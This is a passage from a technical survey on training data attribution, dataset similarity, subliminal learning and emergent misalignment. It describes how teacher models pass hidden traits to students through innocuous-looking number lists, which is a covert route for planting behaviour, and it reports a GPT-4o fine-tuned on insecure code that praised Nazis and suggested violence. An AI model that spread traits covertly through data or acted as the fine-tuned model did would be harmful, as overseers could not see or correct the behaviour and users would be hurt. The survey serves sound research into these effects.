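Retraining noise lowers the score of even a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a classical result to correct for this. If $\rho$ is the true correlation, $\lambda$ is the variance from retraining divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and $R$ is the number of runs per subset, the expected correlation is

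$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, so even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with the usual five. (These are ordinary correlations, but rank correlations fall by a similar amount.) For BERT on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, and the limit for a single run was about 0.92. An LDS of 0.45 could therefore be close to the limit in one setting and well below it in another. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and remove its effect.

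### Differentiating through training

The highest scores of 2025 and 2026 come from computing the influence exactly. *MAGIC* gives every training example a weight that multiplies its loss, then calculates how the final output depends on each weight. It saves the model's state during training and works backwards from the last update to the first, adding up each example's contribution across all steps.

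Exact calculation requires fixing the starting weights, the data order and all other randomness. The prediction is then about how this particular model would have turned out with different data, not how a new one would, so retraining noise doesn't limit the score.

*MAGIC* reports an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 when random 1% subsets of the training data are removed, while the best earlier method it tested scored about 0.25. Part of that gap may arise because the earlier methods are designed to predict an average over runs. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. Exact differentiation scored 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE, which approximates it using a few saved checkpoints, and 0.257 for EK-FAC.

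Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, report the highest figures, on a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories.

| Training | Source | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-2B, LoRA fine-tuning on instructions | *MAGIC* | 0.97 | – |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning on stories | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 | 0.996 |

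These scores are very high, and the fine-tuning results matter most for alignment, where the starting model is usually fixed. But two datasets that each lack a different random 1% of the pool still share about 99% of their examples. The method uses a linear approximation around the full dataset, which becomes less accurate as more of the data changes. The CIFAR-10 score is lower when 5% of the examples are removed, and *MAGIC* reports a further decline at 20%. Training must also be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the data weights have steady effects. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, but a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand often fix this.

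The other obstacle is that each test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A behaviour distance over 1,000 inputs would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas training a model on each dataset takes only two. Exact differentiation is worthwhile only when there are thousands of candidate datasets to compare, or when a single number summarises the behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that one pass can handle any weighted sum of outputs, so the average log-probability of a refusal over 1,000 prompts needs only one pass.

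They also tried to recover individual effects from fewer passes. With 100 passes for 500 test inputs and 1% of the data removed, their best method scored 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories. Those scores are well below the exact method's but better than those of the other low-compute methods they tried.

Quirke and colleagues checked the exact method on a larger model, with 7 billion weights, by removing the 10% of training tokens that most influenced its knowledge of biosecurity. The model's loss on a test of that knowledge rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. Jaburi and others had already used the library in 2025 to trace misaligned behaviour to its training data.

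Predicting a new training run requires predicting the whole distribution of models over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models with different seeds and shift each one by its own predicted change, which gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining would produce. On a task of predicting concrete strength, this sample was closer to the retrained models than the original models were, both in its average and in Wasserstein distance. They note that the LDS tests only the average, and propose versions that also test the variance or the Wasserstein distance. This approach is more useful for behaviour distance because it could predict the share of runs that give each answer, and excess disagreement depends on those shares.

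### Similar text and influential text

This computation would be unnecessary if similar examples had similar effects on a model. Developers often make roughly that assumption when they choose pretraining data, keeping web pages that resemble a "high-quality" source such as Wikipedia. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) compared this practice with choosing data at random and with choosing it using datamodels.

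They used TRAK to estimate how each of about 217 million pieces of web text would change the loss on three target tasks: completing passages, answering questions about a text, and answering quiz questions. Their method, DsDm, keeps the text with the lowest predicted loss. They estimated the effects on small stand-in models and then trained larger ones on the selected text. Averaging the reported accuracies on 15 benchmarks gives:

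| Selection method | Model size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| Classifier trained to recognise high-quality text | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
| Matching the word patterns of high-quality text | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |
| Random, with twice the computation | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |

Both similarity methods did slightly worse than random choice, while the model trained on DsDm's selections matched one trained with twice the computation. The similarity methods still failed to beat random choice when Engstrom and colleagues gave them the same three tasks as targets, so the choice of target does not explain the difference. DsDm often selected text that looked useless. For answering questions about a passage, its selections included a sofa advertisement containing a question and a garbled dictionary entry.

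This is strong evidence against judging pretraining text by its surface features. But the experiment measured benchmark accuracy, so it does not show whether models trained on similar text give similar answers.

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches document by document. They had six small language models from five families each complete 100 prompts. For each prompt and its completion, they ranked 100,000 training documents once by similarity, using a standard search formula based on shared words, and once by influence, using EK-FAC.

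For OLMo2-1B, 11% of the top 100 documents were the same in the similarity and influence rankings, far more than the 0.1% that unrelated rankings would share. Of the 100 most similar documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, while 28% of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar. When the cutoff was 20,000 instead of 1,000, these figures rose to about 80% and 65%. The other models showed broadly the same pattern.

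A document that shares many words with an output is therefore fairly likely to have a high influence score, but many documents with high influence scores share few words with the output. Anders and colleagues also tested how well each measure could separate the other's top 100 documents from random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Influence scored 0.83 at separating out the most similar documents, while similarity scored only 0.63 at separating out the most influential ones. A search for the cause of a behaviour that relies on matching words will probably miss much of the relevant data.

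How much they would miss is uncertain, because Anders and colleagues did not retrain the models to check which ranking was right. EK-FAC's low LDS in Quirke and colleagues' comparison suggests that some of the disagreement is error in the influence scores. The overlap in the top 100 was only 1% with a cruder estimate that left out the Hessian, so an estimate more accurate than EK-FAC might well agree with similarity more often.

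## Experiments that vary training data and compare the resulting models

The surest way to find out whether two datasets produce similar models is to train a model on each and compare the results. Li and colleagues did this with pairs of image classifiers, small language models and variational autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and rebuild it), controlling how much the datasets had in common. This is the most direct test of how shared data affects models, but they compared the models' activations, not their outputs.

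### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing activations is awkward because the tenth number in one network has no particular relation to the tenth number in another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing how each network relates the inputs to one another:

1. Pass the same inputs through both networks and record the activations at a chosen layer as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Subtract the average from each column.
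2. Compute $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large when the first network has similar activations for inputs $i$ and $j$.
3. Treat $K$ and $L$ as two long lists of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the score, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

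Three hypothetical networks process four pictures: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. The first network has a single activation, which is +1 for squares and −1 for circles. The second also has a single activation, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The CKA between these two networks is 0. The third network has both activations, and its CKA with each of the other two is 0.71.

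Two networks can have a high CKA score and still behave differently. Swapping the labels "square" and "circle" in one network's training data can leave its activations unchanged, so the two networks can have a CKA of 1 and disagree on every picture.

A low CKA score doesn't guarantee different behaviour either. Suppose two networks both represent shape and colour, but the shape activation is ten times larger in one and the colour activation is ten times larger in the other. Their last layers can undo the difference, so the outputs can be identical even though CKA is only 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that CKA can approach zero for networks that compute the same function.

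### Controlling the overlap

Li and colleagues varied the overlap between datasets in three ways.

- **Shared examples.** Both datasets cover the same classes, and a chosen fraction of the examples in each class appears in both.
- **Shared classes.** The datasets have a chosen fraction of their classes in common. For text, the "classes" are whole collections, such as Shakespeare's plays or computer code. Shared classes bring shared examples with them, so both kinds of overlap increase together.
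- **Identical pictures with different labels.** Every picture shows a digit and a coloured shape. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learns to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learns two attributes, one of which is common to both. At the highest level, both learn all three.

The experiments used ten pairs of models trained with different seeds for each image setting and six pairs for each text setting. They measured CKA both on test data similar to the training data and on unfamiliar data.

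CKA rose with overlap in nearly every setting, even when the pictures were identical and only the labels changed. Li and colleagues measured the strength of each relation by mutual information, which is how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It is zero if the two are unrelated.

| What the datasets share | Mutual information with CKA |
|---|---|
| Examples | 0.360 |
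| Labelling, with identical pictures | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.747 |

These numbers are not strictly comparable, so we can't conclude from them that shared labelling matters more than shared examples. The relabelling experiment used one architecture and three levels of overlap, while the other two figures average over all the architectures, including the autoencoders, whose results contained several exceptions to the trend. Also, two sets of CIFAR-10 pictures with no picture in common still show the same ten kinds of object, so sharing examples can make less of a difference.

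The relabelling experiment has its own confound, because the number of classes grows from about ten at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. A network that must tell 800 classes apart has to represent shape, colour and digit, so some of the increase in similarity may come from the tasks becoming more detailed rather than more alike.

Other exceptions were the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, whose CKA on familiar test pictures fell when they shared more classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to a wider spread of activations, which they saw in two-dimensional plots. This is doubtful because multiplying all the activations by the same number doesn't affect CKA. A simpler possibility is that the test pictures came from the shared classes, so more overlap also meant a more varied test set.

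### From activations to outputs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt et al., 2025) compared 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, pairs of models with similar activations, as measured by CKA, also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. CKA would probably predict behaviour distance on ImageNet no better than it predicts differences in accuracy, because models can have similar accuracy but give quite different answers.

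CKA also depends on the inputs and the layer. Ciernik and colleagues found that the similarities of model pairs on one image dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with their similarities on another. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compared versions of a network pretrained on different synthetic databases. CKA was about 0.94 in the first half of the layers and between 0.72 and 0.82 in the second half, so a comparison of only the early layers would have suggested that the choice of data hardly mattered.

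A few experiments compare outputs directly. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether systems built from the same components fail the same people, as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. They divided the observed rate at which all the models fail a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people independently, both will fail the same person 1% of the time. If the observed rate is 3%, the ratio is 3.

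On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a new last layer led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole network. So even when two models start from the same pretrained model, the method used to adapt them partly determines how similar their mistakes are.

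*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) measured how often the outputs of two language models matched, token by token. Two versions of Pythia-1.4B, trained separately on a large text collection and on a copy with duplicates removed, scored 0.798. The first version and a model fine-tuned from it scored 0.771. The fine-tuning run therefore changed the outputs more than retraining from scratch on nearly the same text did. This is a single comparison, and the prompts came from the original collection, which probably favours the two models trained only on that text.

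### Small models as stand-ins

One way to measure the similarity of two datasets is to train a small model on each and measure the behaviour distance between the models. Unlike OTDD or Task2Vec, this method detects swapped label names, and unlike a linear datamodel, it accounts for examples that affect the model only in combination. It is useful for predicting how similar large models will be if datasets that produce similar small models also produce similar large ones.

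Gao and Chaudhari's five image tasks gave only a weak match between two network sizes, but evidence from language models is more encouraging. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Six of the training datasets came from single sources, including Wikipedia, books and Markdown files. The other four came from selection methods, one of which was designed to pick the most harmful text.

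Across the ten datasets, the losses of a model with 57 million weights closely tracked those of the largest model, though it took 175 times less compute to train. (An appendix gives 80 million weights and 85 times less compute for the same comparison.) The relation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. For the smallest model, which used 370 times less compute, the relation was weaker still on these two tests but remained strong on the other four.

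Small models can be informative even when they perform poorly on a task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still tracked those of the large model. Training on better data can lead a model to assign slightly more probability to the right answer, even if it never ranks that answer first.

Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because a model of any size trained on Markdown files will be bad at predicting stories. Average loss also doesn't show which inputs a model gets wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore compared losses on individual test examples, which reflect a model's behaviour more closely. Small and large models agreed well on the great majority of HellaSwag examples but less well on SQuAD. So a small model that correctly predicts which dataset gives the lower loss may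 still predict a large model's individual answers poorly.

Training on twenty datasets with three seeds each requires 60 runs. With the 57-million-weight model, these would take about a third of the compute of a single large run and cover all 190 pairs of datasets. Data attribution can take more compute. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that using TRAK to score 80 million training examples for 1,000 test examples takes about 210 times as much compute as training the 125-million-weight model it uses.

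Small models can also reduce the compute needed for attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK scores with small image classifiers and used the scores to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the classifiers were 1,000 times smaller. But 0.21 is already low, and a more accurate attribution method might lose much more accuracy if its scores were calculated with a small model.

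### Choosing between similar datasets

The ten datasets above differ a great deal, and it is harder to rank datasets that developers might plausibly choose between. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes and with three seeds. Many of the collections are variants of one another, with different filters or mixtures. Ranking the collections by their models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two collections would give the better model with 1 billion weights in about 80% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing, and was wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs.

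Retraining noise makes some mistakes unavoidable. For some collections, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs of the largest models reached two percentage points. Small models predicted results well for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but hardly at all for the yes/no questions in BoolQ. Predictions improved a lot when Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. They could then predict over 80% of comparisons on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the large model's compute. Behaviour distances between small models should probably use probabilities for the same reason.

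Training settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets even when the model size stays the same. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a collection of web text and on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. The original collection produced the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

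They explain this with a single training step. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the test data, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the test loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first term is the benefit of moving in a useful direction, and the second is the penalty for overshooting. Suppose $g_{\text{val}}^{\top} g$ is 1.0 for dataset $A$ and 0.8 for dataset $B$, while $g^{\top} H g$ is 4 for $A$ and 1 for $B$. At a learning rate of 0.01, $A$ reduces the loss by 0.0098 and $B$ by about 0.0080. At 0.2, $B$ reduces the loss more than $A$ does, by 0.14 compared with 0.12.

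Wang and colleagues recommend training small models with a very low learning rate, which makes the second term negligible. They ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001.

This works well for picking the best dataset, but it is less clearly suited to predicting behaviour. The large model will train at an ordinary learning rate, so the effects that a low rate suppresses may cause some of the differences in its outputs between datasets.

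### Text similarity and pretraining results

A measure based only on the text would avoid training models. Many such measures are based on the assumption that a model does better on tasks that resemble its pretraining data. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) tests this "similarity hypothesis" with measures that use word frequencies, embeddings and how well a model predicts the text.

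The hypothesis that a language model scores higher on text more similar to its pretraining data held when the task stayed the same. Researchers used Pythia-6.9B, which was pretrained mostly on English, to classify forum posts as being about bicycles or theoretical computer science. Its score was highest in English and fell as they translated more of each post into another language. The hypothesis failed across the varied tasks of BIG-bench Lite, where none of 30 correlations between similarity and score was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With fewer than 20 tasks, only a very strong correlation would have been significant, so the strongest one, −0.67 between a word-frequency distance and one model's score, may well be real.

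Task difficulty explains much of the failure. When Yauney and colleagues had models classify the same kind of forum post by whether it was written before or after noon, accuracy fell to chance, even though the text was about as similar to the pretraining data as before. Difficulty is less of a problem when comparing two training datasets, because both models are tested on the same task. A more serious problem is that the similarity measures did not correlate significantly with one another, so whether two datasets count as "similar" can depend on the measure used.

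In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) tested which embeddings are suitable for comparing pretraining text. They grouped texts by their embeddings and checked whether the texts in each group had similar losses under a partly trained model with 1.7 billion weights. Their score is the variance of the losses across all the texts divided by the average variance within a group, so random groups score 1.

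The best embeddings came from a 200-million-weight version of the same language model, trained on the same collection. Gecko, a newer embedding model designed for search, was no better by this measure than older general-purpose ones. Embeddings that are good at finding relevant documents are therefore not necessarily good at finding text that a language model treats alike.

Sam and colleagues also used each embedding to choose a varied training set by keeping one example from each group of near neighbours. Models trained on random text averaged 51.9 on 23 tasks, compared with 53.8 for models trained on text chosen with the small model's output embeddings and 53.3 for those trained on text chosen with Gecko. The gains are modest, and almost 60% of Gecko's comes from one task, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

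Similar loss is also a limited measure of similarity, because a model can predict two texts about equally well and still learn different things from them. For example, a recipe and a legal notice could have the same loss, but training on each could change the model's weights in quite different directions.

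## Subliminal learning: data that carries a trait without showing it

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data with no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described it in 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*. It is probably the clearest case of similar-looking datasets producing models that behave differently.

### The experiment

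The standard version has four steps:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before every conversation, tells a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and then ask for its favourite animal. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher.

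The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. With a rank-1 LoRA, the student named cats as its favourite animal in 87% of answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* by Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reports that, before such training, the same model names the target animal about 5% of the time, averaged across four animals.

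Cloud and colleagues ran several controls. Language models could not identify the teacher's preferred animal from the numbers. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), so their order seemed to matter as well as their frequency. The most important control used a student built on a different model from the teacher. When a Qwen model was trained on numbers generated by GPT-4.1, the preference did not transfer.

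More complicated traits can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

In another experiment, the teacher replied in French whenever a question contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists replied in French to 23.5% of such questions and to none with male names. A behaviour distance measured on questions without female names would not have detected this.

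### One step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why shared starting weights help. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training the teacher changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any given input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its own weights change by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between the two changes is

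$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step either moves it in the teacher's direction or has no component in that direction. This holds for any input, even one unrelated to the trait. If $\Delta$ came from a step that made the teacher better at naming owls, the student's step will either make the student better at naming owls too or leave its ability unchanged, as long as both steps are small enough.

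For example, suppose a model has two weights and its output on the input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The "trait" is its output on $(0,1)$. Teacher and student both start with weights $(0,0)$, and training moves the teacher to $(0,0.2)$. The student trains only on the input $(1,1)$, with the teacher's output of 0.2 as the target. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the student to $(0.1,0.1)$, so its output on $(0,1)$ rises from 0 to 0.1, half the teacher's value.

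A student that starts at $(0.6,0)$ outputs 0.6 on the same training input, which is too high. The same kind of step moves it to $(0.4,-0.2)$, and its output on $(0,1)$ falls from 0 to −0.2. The trait moves in the opposite direction even though the training data are identical.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network for recognising handwritten digits, which had a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on digits. They then trained a student with the same initial weights only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and the student also learned to classify digits.

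The theorem covers one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the alignment isn't guaranteed to persist once the student has left the shared starting point. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that students on a similar digit task did better as the teacher moved further from the starting point, up to a point, and then got worse.

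The overlap can also be close to zero. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to recognise digits normally but to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained students with the same starting weights as the teacher only on its outputs for digits. A narrow, simple network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, while two convolutional networks picked up almost none of it. Shared starting weights therefore don't guarantee transfer, because the training data must also reflect the relevant part of the teacher's change.

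### Different starting weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later tested whether shared weights are necessary, using small Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

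| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. Still, every row had far more successes than chance would produce. Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. The theorem doesn't explain this transfer, because the teacher and student start fine-tuning from the same weights only in the first row.

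Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same one million number lists, all generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Because both students trained on the same data, no distance between datasets could account for this difference, just as none could when Ramesh and colleagues changed the training method.

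### Detecting a difference and knowing what it does

Suppose a model that prefers cats generates one set of number lists, and a copy of it that prefers owls generates another. The lists are of the same kind and format, and none mention animals. A measure based on words or general-purpose text embeddings has little basis for distinguishing the two sets, but two students, one trained on each set, can end up with different favourite animals.

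It doesn't follow that no statistic of the data could detect the difference. Hu and colleagues show that, in theory, the data identify the system prompt that produced them. If $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt, the original model's expected loss on the data when given some other prompt $s$ is

$$\text{loss}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x,s)\big),$$

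where $x$ is a request to continue a list. The divergence is zero for the true prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other. With unlimited data and a perfect search, one could therefore recover the prompt by finding the one that makes the numbers most predictable. (The proof ignores the filtering of replies.)

Their practical method, SALVE, first learns a sequence of artificial embeddings that acts as a system prompt. It then asks the model to put the sequence into words and keeps the wording that best predicts the numbers. With 10,000 lists per animal, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When another language model instead proposed prompts based on examples and the scores of earlier attempts, the search never succeeded.

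SALVE succeeds because it uses the teacher's own model, which supports including the learner in the measurement. But it also recovered the animal from datasets that hardly changed the students trained on them, some of which were Llama models. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, in both training and testing, made those Llama students acquire the preference. A trait can therefore be detectable in the data even when a particular training setup doesn't pass it on.

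Number frequencies alone can carry part of the signal. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced every number in another model's replies with a random draw from those frequencies. The new data kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. This seems to conflict with the shuffling control of Cloud and colleagues, which destroyed the effect even though it preserved the frequencies. The difference may be that Cloud and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, while Tang and colleagues did not.

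A histogram could therefore distinguish some of these datasets without a learner. It would not show which animal either student will prefer, because a number's effect depends on the model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary study, Long and Paulo (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher. They excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers that they estimated would most reduce the model's preference for elephants. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%, while excluding a random 27% had almost no effect. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model pretrained with different seeds.

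Teachers with opposite traits can also produce students with the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared students of a teacher told to love cats with students of one told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. But the result depends on the trait. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

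### A few decisive tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed the first explanation, token entanglement, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. They suggested that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher that favors owls would then write those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them would become more likely to answer "owl".

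Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that transfer persists without the entangled tokens. They traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Where several numbers are about equally likely, a teacher's preference can change which one it chooses. Training only on the divergence tokens preserved the transfer, and leaving them out of the loss mostly removed it.

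*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's log-probability under a prompt with the trait and under a neutral prompt. In sequences from an owl-loving teacher, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total on average. Averaging over all tokens, as most text embeddings do, could easily dilute such a signal.

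These results locate the signal but don't explain how it changes the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the system prompt mainly shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because it makes the numbers easier to predict. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference transferred. Removing the learned direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of its preference, so the shift explains most of the preference but not all of it. This explanation also suggests a way to predict, before training, which preferences will transfer.

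This account helps explain why transfer between models is weak. Adding a trait's direction to a model usually made the model better at predicting numbers it had written with that trait. But when Blank and colleagues added OLMo's directions to OLMo, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on a narrow choice of training method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number lists at a range of LoRA ranks. Transfer rose with rank and then fell, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats but at much higher ranks for eagles and wolves.

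The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that named wolves for students trained with Qwen's default prompt. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 22.0 |
| None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
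| "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.5 |

At rank 32, removing the system prompt reduced the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. The rates in the lower two rows hardly vary with rank, so they may mostly reflect how the prompt itself affects the answer. The contrast was greater for students trained with the ChatGPT prompt. At rank 8, they named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's prompt.

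Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about rank because Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, and low ranks need much higher ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples, only 3% of the model's answers were cats, but full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that limits on how freely a model can fit individual examples favour a simple change, such as a preference for cats, over memorising the numbers.

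Other results also count against the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, observed it in larger models when they gave the teacher its preference by adding a vector to its activations instead of using a system prompt. But Blank and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. The disagreement is mostly about whether these failures reflect a basic limit or too little data, and the experiments with more data favour the second explanation.

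It is less clear how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, while a developer would normally choose the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data. When they used that criterion, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected transfer much more than the training seed did. Two datasets generated by the same teacher with the same prompt can therefore differ in how strongly they pass on its preference.

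Cloud and colleagues obtained their most consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. With Qwen2.5-7B, they found transfer for only a few animals. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT results came from LoRA, full fine-tuning or some other method.

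## Emergent misalignment: different datasets that produce the same behaviour

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Datasets with very little text in common can have this effect. This is largely the reverse of subliminal learning, where datasets that look almost identical produce different models.

### Insecure code and its controls

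Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the replies did not mention one. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a quick way to make money. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was only 47.4%.

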